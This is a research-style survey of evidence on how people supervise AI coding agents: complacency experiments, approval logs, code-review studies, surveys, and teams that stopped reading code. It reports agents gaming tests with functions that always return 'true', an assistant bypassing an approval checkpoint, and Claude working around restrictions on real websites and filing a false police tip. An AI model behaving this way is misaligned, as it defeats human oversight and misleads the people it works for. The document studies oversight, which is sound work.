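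Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the attention problem in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to catch any engine faults it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the engine display caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

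Participants in this experiment therefore became complacent only when they had other work to do, as developers supervising several agents normally have. Developers may also check a steady agent less than an erratic one, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The percentages may not apply to code review, because the participants were watching gauges, and reading a code change is a more active task.

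### Learning to code with AI

New developers may never acquire the skills that Bainbridge worried people would lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster.

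The people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Scores within the AI group varied widely depending on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
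| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have asked better questions. But the results suggest that people can still learn while using AI if they make the effort to understand the code.

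Reviewing an agent's edits does not guarantee that a person understands the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code and showed each edit for approval, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate games faster but understood their own code much less well. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to score lower. When both groups later extended their games without the agent, its users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for their better starting code.

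When less experienced students used the agent, they produced games as accurate as those of stronger students but understood the games less. A manager who looks only at finished work could therefore promote someone who cannot follow the code to reviewer. Neither experiment followed experienced developers long enough to see whether they lost skills they already had.

### Months, rare failures and deadlines

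Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. The Trio tasks took at most 35 minutes, so the quiz measured what people learned in one sitting, not whether they would catch up after a month on the job. METR's trials ran for months, but they compared individual tasks, so they would miss a gradual loss of skill that affected a developer's work equally with and without AI. Measuring that loss would require assigning people to work with or without agents for a year, and METR has already had trouble finding volunteers for single tasks.

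These experiments are also too small to measure rare failures. If one change in 10,000 contains a disastrous fault, a trial the size of METR's first one has about a 2.4% chance of including even one. A 95% chance would require roughly 30,000 changes. Researchers can plant faults instead, but a person who finds a fault in every second change will probably stay more alert than one who finds a fault every few months. In Shen and colleagues' test, more than half of the changes were wrong. Deliberate sabotage may also be harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge identified adversarial security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

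The participants also did not face the pressures of a company trying to ship before a rival. METR paid its developers by the hour, so reviewing carefully did not reduce their pay, and they worked on projects they cared about that had high standards for accepting code. A reviewer whose bonus depends on releases has a reason to approve changes sooner. To test the effect of that incentive, researchers could pay some reviewers by the hour and others by the number of changes approved, then compare how many planted faults each group lets through.

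## What usage logs and code repositories show

Usage logs and code repositories record how people supervise coding agents in their ordinary work, over months and under real deadlines. The companies that make the agents hold the logs, but anyone can read the public repositories on GitHub. Both sources record actions such as approvals, comments and merges, so researchers have to infer whether the person understood the code.

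### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from its API, through which other companies build products on its models. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

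More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Most turns are too short to leave the agent unsupervised for long; the median is about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models.

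People were less involved in harder work. A Claude model classified individual actions on the API and labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

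### Better-aimed supervision or fading attention

Anthropic interprets the increase in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. This interpretation has some support, since users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction.

The same numbers could come from people who have stopped paying attention. A user who lets the agent run and looks up only when it seems stuck will also interrupt more than one who approves each command. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Interruptions could also rise without any change in how closely people watch, because a user who sees every command can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while under automatic approval the log records the same objection as an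 interruption.

The approval figures also compare different people. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually trusting from the start.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether people interrupt the turns that are going wrong. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 turns and the user interrupts 90. Interrupting at random would stop four or five of the faulty turns, so a user who stops five is doing about as well as chance. A user who stops 40 is supervising well.

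Anthropic could test this by having independent reviewers label a sample of turns as sound or faulty, and by following the same users from their first sessions onward. It could also log whether users open the edited files before accepting them, and compare how many faults later turn up in work approved automatically and in work approved step by step. Anthropic has since run a more direct test, in which it planted a dangerous command to see who would stop it.

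### Permission prompts and auto mode

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently still read them, though plans may be wrong more often than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

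Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip this check. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting.

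Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

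The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, refusing 5% of those compared with 15% of the ones it blocked.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the earlier experiments on complacency. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many of them would see 50 prompts fairly quickly.

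The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer may look harder at a command that could delete a real database. The planted commands were also obvious. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Attentive users have an advantage here because they know what they approved. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

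Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the system did not flag.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, and it decides which of its tests to publish. Even so, the result for human approval is bad enough that it would still be poor after correcting for a fairly large bias. Companies also have a reason to switch to auto mode, because its users on Anthropic's business plans merge about 25% more changes. Companies can drop the approval prompts and still keep human oversight. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro both use auto mode, and their engineers still receive the agents' finished changes for review.

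### Who reviews agents' changes in public repositories

Public repositories record who reviewed each change, but studies of them disagree widely about how many agent-written changes people review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written changes from 2025 in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users). They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. AI tools alone had reviewed more than half of the rest, and a person had reviewed 16% of the total.

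In projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, people reviewed 30.1% of the 9,616 agent-written changes and 30.8% of the 5,574 human-written ones. The low rate for agent-written changes therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight collapsed. People's comments differed more clearly, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of those on agent-written changes and less than 2% of those on human-written changes.

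*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used the same collection of changes, but kept only closed ones from projects with at least 500 stars. Of these 11,048 changes, 1,249 had no human comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used another collection and followed merged changes over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied merged changes in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI.

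| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agent-written or AI-assisted | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No review by a person | 84% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No review by a person | 70% | 69% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | No comment by a person | 11% | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged without human review | over 50% | about 14% |
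| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged without human review | about 14% | about 14% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Merged without review by a second person | about 28% | about 20% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which projects are studied and what counts as a review. A developer who starts an agent, reads its change and merges it may leave no record of having read it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer didn't write the code and may well spot faults in it, but is likely to share any misunderstanding in the instructions.

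The fall in unreviewed merges from over 50% to about 14% is the best evidence in these studies that oversight can recover. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to review it much as they review each other's. Unreviewed merges fell while agents were improving, when one might have expected people to check less. But the figure doesn't distinguish a quick approval from an hour of reading.

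Agents' changes also merge several times faster than human-written ones and attract less discussion per line. Reviewers may be scrutinizing them less, or developers may have checked the work before proposing it. AI-generated code that people do discuss can still get more review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which it went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

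*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) analysed 3,109 changes and found that 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. People may ignore a change that nobody wants while a tool still comments on it, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse.

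Studies that rely on labels also miss many agent-written changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that configure servers and networks, and identified 27,842 undisclosed agent-written changes and 10,779 disclosed ones. Projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed changes and 78.9% of the human-written ones. But within the same project, and after adjusting for factors such as size, the undisclosed changes were four percentage points less likely to be merged than human-written ones.

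### More approvals and fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers become less careful. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes and had together submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same period, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

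Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits these results better than earned trust does. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect the code as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, because a reviewer who reads a better change just as closely will find less to comment on, and an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes.

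The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. But experience and date increase together for each person, and half of the reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also looked for habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments. Half of the comments were 11 words or shorter, which is too little text for many measures of wording to work well.

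The amount of code may affect oversight more than reviewers' attitudes do. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved sets of edits, in 2025, and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers' median time to respond to an agent's change rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog.

Bodkin and colleagues compared merged changes from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the three quarters ending in June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 changes. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share reviewed by a second person held at about 80%. But by June 2026, the number of comments people wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

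Over the same period, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%, almost tripling it. Multiplying this by the comment rates suggests that the total number of comments stayed roughly the same or rose by up to 30%. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover somewhat different groups. Still, reviewers seem more likely to be spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code than to have stopped trying.

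Review was least common for the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. A second person reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024, but less than 30% at the lowest point in the later period. In projects active throughout, the share was about 40%. These accounts use automation tools to submit changes in bulk, so they may be an early indication of what happens when one person runs many agents.

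### Faults that turn up after the merge

A drop in comments would matter little if merged code contained no more faults than before, but few repository studies follow the code after the merge. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code changes had needed further revision. These revisions were probably made before the merge, which would mean somebody was still finding problems.

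*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looks for later fixes to agent-written changes that projects had already merged. People and a language model check whether each later edit repairs the agent's work, because programmers also rewrite sound code, for example to add a feature.

Counts of fixes and of reverts (which undo a change completely) include only the faults that somebody noticed, so even accurate counts can mislead. A project that stops reading its agents' code may record fewer fixes for a while, just as a project with better agents would. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of merged changes from each.

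### Code review inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Company code may be reviewed quite differently from code in public repositories. Volunteers can leave a change open for months. A company can require an approval before every merge and pay people to review changes, but it also has release dates to meet.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. The company warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fairly good measure of reviewers' workload. Reading eight times as much code at the same pace would turn one hour of daily review into eight.

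Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, but it doesn't say how many changes are still read by a person as well as by its automated reviewer. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code, but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good. That makes it harder to justify waiting for a human reviewer.

By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to figures cited by Bodkin and colleagues. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the code.

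In December 2025, OpenAI said that Codex, its coding agent, reviewed every internal change and that engineers who used Codex merged about 70% more changes. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing except watch their agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

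Even so, over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interventions are better evidence of active supervision than a count of approvals, because somebody had to notice that the agent needed help. But both companies use interventions to measure how well their agents perform, so a fall in the number looks like progress even if people have stopped checking.

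## What developers and companies report

Logs and repositories show that somebody approved a change, but seldom what that person checked first. Developers describe this in interviews, surveys and essays. Their accounts are poor measurements. For example, the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But the accounts do explain how people supervise agents from day to day, and what some teams rely on once they stop reading code.

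### How 17 developers supervise their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had programmed for seven years or more and used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Their supervision started well before the agent wrote any code:

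| Stage | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
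| While the agent worked | Glanced at its log and noticed if it ran unusually long | Correcting it midway often failed, so some stopped it and started again |
| After it finished | Read the changes, ran tests, asked another model to check | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every fix |

Counts of approvals and interruptions leave out the first two stages. Few of the developers watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks and could wait for the result. They talked most about reviewing finished code. One developer spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked in order to change something as small as a font size.

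The developers read the agent's code more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line because colleagues in meetings made decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

To save time, the developers used four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan is good, its work probably followed the plan.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
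- A quick look at the code or the agent's summary will reveal any problems.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But the first three rely on material that the agent often wrote itself, and the fourth makes people least careful in the areas they know least about. One developer read every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and shipped it after deciding that the lines "looked legit". Their review covered all the code but provided almost no check on it. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same mistakes.

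Agents in mid-2025 also handled much shorter tasks than those in late 2026. A quick look may be enough to check a small function, but it covers far less of a change that would have taken a person a day to write.

### Surveys of engineers and their managers

Larger surveys suggest that many reviewers approve code they only partly understand. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review software, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote.

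In the same survey, 82% said developers at their companies still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so at least 29% must use both methods. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Reviewing only the changes that need a closer look would reduce this reading, but 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes those are.

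Other recent surveys also have commercial backers, and the bottleneck they report tends to be closely related to what the backer sells. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, a company that works on finding the causes of software faults. In that survey, the main bottleneck was debugging, understanding and maintaining code.

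Engineering leaders and developers also give different answers about review time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The end of manual code review?*, cites a survey of 500 engineering leaders that LeadDev ran with Harness, a seller of software-delivery tools. Of those leaders, 57% still required a person to review every line of AI-generated code, and 29% reported more time spent on review than before AI tools arrived. BairesDev, an outsourcing company, asked developers a similar question, and 67% said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. The questions were worded differently, but managers may also underestimate how much reviewing their staff do.

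*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a Microsoft study from 2013, before there was a market for AI review. Researchers asked developers why they reviewed code, and the most common answer was to find defects. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects. Reviewers used the rest to teach, share context, suggest a better approach or uphold the team's habits. Developers may therefore describe their own reviewing quite inaccurately, even without influence from vendors.

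The growth in reviewers' workload can be measured. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) reports that at Meta, lines of code per change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would roughly triple the code each developer submits. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

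### A checkpoint that the agent could skip

An agent may move on before a developer who wants to check every change can do so. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes this happening while Weber was building a program to help grade exams. An AI assistant wrote all the code. Weber approved each specification, required tests, and tried the running program on real data, but did not review the code line by line.

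On the fifth day she added a step requiring the assistant to propose each change separately and wait for automatic tests and her approval before merging it, but nothing enforced this. The same day, while repairing a set of faulty screens, the assistant planned, edited and committed its work many times in a single turn. Only five of that day's 39 code commits had a written specification, and eight versions of the user interface were released without a test. People could see this only afterwards, from the record.

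On the sixth day, a guard blocked the assistant from writing to the main branch, the shared version of the code. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 came with a test and 22 with a specification. Weber and colleagues call their before-and-after comparison anecdotal, and tests and specifications are probably more likely to be skipped during an emergency repair anyway. The mechanism is still convincing. With older tools that only suggested the next few words, every edit went through the programmer. An agent that commits its own work removes that automatic check, so a person has to replace it.

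An agent can talk a person out of a good decision, and a locked branch does not prevent that. Weber proposed moving the scoring rules into one shared module, but the assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and she agreed. That afternoon the program gained a second grading method, the separate copies of the rules no longer matched, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results without any warning.

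Weber was the program's developer, user and expert, so a judgment about it took her only a few minutes. On most teams, the person who knows what the software should do is not the developer and has other work to do. Weber also found the worst fault herself, which was that edits to one exam were appearing in another even though several hundred tests had passed.

### Turning failures into fixed rules

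Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, tested whether a project could keep its quality if people read almost none of its code. One of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks directing Claude as it built a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The project produced 18,662 commits, about 220 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken him more than 18 hours a day.

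He studied the failures instead of reading the code. For each one, he decided whether the mistake was isolated or likely to recur. If it was likely to recur, he changed the design so that agents could no longer make it, or added an automatic check that caught it. Later agents then had to work within the new design or pass the new check.

At first, for example, he had agents audit other agents' code for violations of the boundaries between parts of the system. As the code grew, the audits became expensive and their results inconsistent. He then wrote a formal description of each part, listing its files and the checks that applied to it. Ordinary programs that give the same answer every time gradually replaced the auditing agents.

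By the end, the project had 420,000 lines of product code and 1.16 million lines of supporting tests, checks, documentation and tools. It included 577 automatic checks written specifically for the project. Human judgment still played a part, through rules that apply to every change and are not affected by fatigue.

The professor accepted any work that showed no sign of a problem, so the method depends on failures being noticeable. Some failures came to light only when users reported documents that had passed the accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning. Users would be much less likely to notice a backdoor, since the software would still do everything they expected.

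One expert working on his own new project is also a favourable case. He had 16 years of experience and could change any rule, while an engineer in a large company may have to ask three other teams. Davis and colleagues did not compare the result with a version that people had reviewed, so the project shows that one person can ship a working system this way but provides very little evidence about how many faults remain.

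### Teams that have stopped reading code

Some companies forbid people to read the code. StrongDM, a security company, formed a three-person AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's chief technology officer sets out two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy's reason is that a Claude model released in October 2024 tended to improve its work as a long task went on, whereas earlier models had piled up errors until the program collapsed.

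At StrongDM, ordinary tests did not work as a replacement for reviewers because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true", which passed a narrow test. The company now uses scenarios, descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

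StrongDM's AI team also built working imitations of six services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026).

The scenarios are somewhat independent of the agent, which cannot access or rewrite them. The imitations are a weaker point, because coding agents built them largely from the services' public documentation. Weber's serious faults appeared where her tests had replaced a real browser or service with a stand-in. StrongDM reduces this risk by requiring its copies to work with the services' widely used client libraries. McCarthy's account gives no count of the faults that reached customers.

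The method may also cost more than the reviewers it replaces. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and doubts that many businesses could afford it. A team can stop reading the code for much less, since Davis's colleague spent about $2,000 on Claude subscriptions in 12 weeks, though the colleague's salary for that time was $50,000.

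In a later interview, Willison called the two rules "clear insanity", particularly for security software, but thought this also made the team worth watching. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upends how people assign responsibility for what software does.

Individual engineers have made the same choice. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) concedes that it "isn't safe to stop reading code" but has stopped anyway, because he sees the risk as part of working at the speed he has already accepted. He relies on automatic rules and on reviews by several models, each given different material, such as only the change, the whole codebase or only the specification. He still writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. He accepts somewhat more downtime as a result, and says that people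 now need another way to learn the codebase, which review used to teach them.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has kept human review for some of its code changes. A program assesses the risk of each change to determine whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people, but changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team's goal is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%.

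That is encouraging, but a team that made twice as many changes and undid them at 60% of the old rate would still have 20% more changes to undo. The team also changed its tests, its AI reviewers and its release process, so it is hard to isolate the effect of people reading less code.

*GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub now lets its Copilot agent approve code changes as well as comment on them. Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of the programming-tools company JetBrains, told Stokel-Walker that in two years hardly any engineering organisation would still review code by hand. He expects people to set the rules that agents must follow instead. At JetBrains, one agent received contradictory instructions from two employees and stopped work until they resolved the conflict.

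### An owner for every change

Addy Osmani takes a position between these teams and traditional review. In *Agentic Code Review* (June 2026), he called review the most valuable skill in software. By September he argued that much code no longer needs a careful human reader, but that every change still needs some review and a person who decides to ship it and answers for the result. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code.

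According to Osmani, how soon that happens depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for the shop's monthly export but hard for code that moves money or controls who may read medical records. Osmani says he is not neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code. He also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account.

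Osmani argues persuasively about which code people can stop reading first, but less so about what makes someone an owner. A person can be answerable for a change without having the information or skill to judge it, and the survey suggests that this is already common. 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is responsible for it when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a program merges it. Osmani lets the owner decide how closely to read, but that requires knowing which changes are risky, and most respondents said their reviewers do not consistently know.

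Houck adds that reading changes is one of the ways people come to understand the software. Osmani's own example supports this, since 86% of the comments in the Microsoft study were about something other than defects. If owners stop reading, their decisions may be sound for a year or two while they still remember how the system works, and then get worse. In *Make the change easy, then make the easy change*, Dudycz (2026) says he never much liked pull requests but has always defended their review step. He argues that people should understand what a practice is for before they remove it.

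Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the best answer to Houck. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she asks why teams wait until the code is finished to share knowledge or discuss the design. She would have people design together and work in pairs, and keep human review for exceptional changes, such as those that cross a security boundary or that the team feels unsure about.

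Pairing could preserve understanding better than a hurried review of a finished change. But it takes two people's time from the start, so a company that drops review to save money is unlikely to pay for pairing instead.

### What companies did after things went wrong

Companies sometimes bring back human checks after failures. Davis and colleagues cite a Financial Times report from March 2026 that Amazon had called an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. They also cite a social media post about four severe outages in one week, with internal memos listing AI-assisted changes as a contributing factor. Amazon reportedly began requiring sign-off for such changes.

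Listing coding agents as a contributing factor doesn't establish that they caused the outages, and companies had severe outages long before using them. The rule does show that a large company can decide that speed has done it too much harm. It restores meaningful oversight if the people who sign have the time and knowledge to refuse bad changes. But if their queue grows as fast as Meta's, the rule may do little more than identify someone to blame.

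CodeRabbit uses a more selective version with its own staff. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tallies each engineer's defects, and anyone who releases risky work unreviewed must then have a colleague check such work until their tally improves. This directs scarce attention to where failures have already occurred, but it relies on someone tracing each defect back to its source.

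In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

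In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic studies its models closely but took two months to detect and report the tip. Fortune reported that the police, who had marked it as spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's restriction is more like Weber's locked branch than Amazon's sign-off, because the restriction and the locked branch both work without anyone staying alert. That is a considerable advantage, since human testers caught so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But a company can cut off internet access much more easily during a test than when an agent needs the internet to do its job.

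### Whose experience becomes public

The essays come mostly from people for whom the method worked or who sell something related to it. StrongDM, Davis's colleague and Weber also started with new software. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, points out that most teams do not, and compares those teams to self-driving cars that have to share the road with human drivers. In an old codebase, much of what a change can break is known only to the people who work on the code, and no scenario or automatic rule covers it yet.

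Companies have good reasons to keep their failures private, since disclosing them can lose customers, prompt lawsuits and lower the share price. In the interview study, developers outside Microsoft hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between companies that make agents, so 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft. Weber and Davis reported their failures in detail, but they are academics writing about their own projects.

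Some of the bias in these reports runs against agents. More than eight million people saw a post by an engineer who, two weeks into a job at a big company, described spending the days pressing enter on code that nobody reads. A team that stopped reading routine changes for a year without anything breaking would attract far less attention. After a recent outage of Microsoft's email service, people on social media raised worries about AI-generated code, but those worries are not evidence that an agent caused the outage.

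Defect counts from before and after a company stopped reading its code would be more useful than any of these stories. Few companies could supply them. In the CodeRabbit survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations track how much AI they use, but only 22% said their organisations track the defects that escape review and reach production.

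## Economic models of when competition removes the reviewer

Most companies don't count the faults that escape review, so they can't say how much their reviewers are worth. A simple model can still show which numbers matter, and why a company might stop paying for review even when its benefit to everyone else exceeds its cost.

### When it pays to review a change

Suppose a company can have a person read each agent-written change before release. Let

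- *p* be the chance that the change still has a serious defect after the automated checks
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches it
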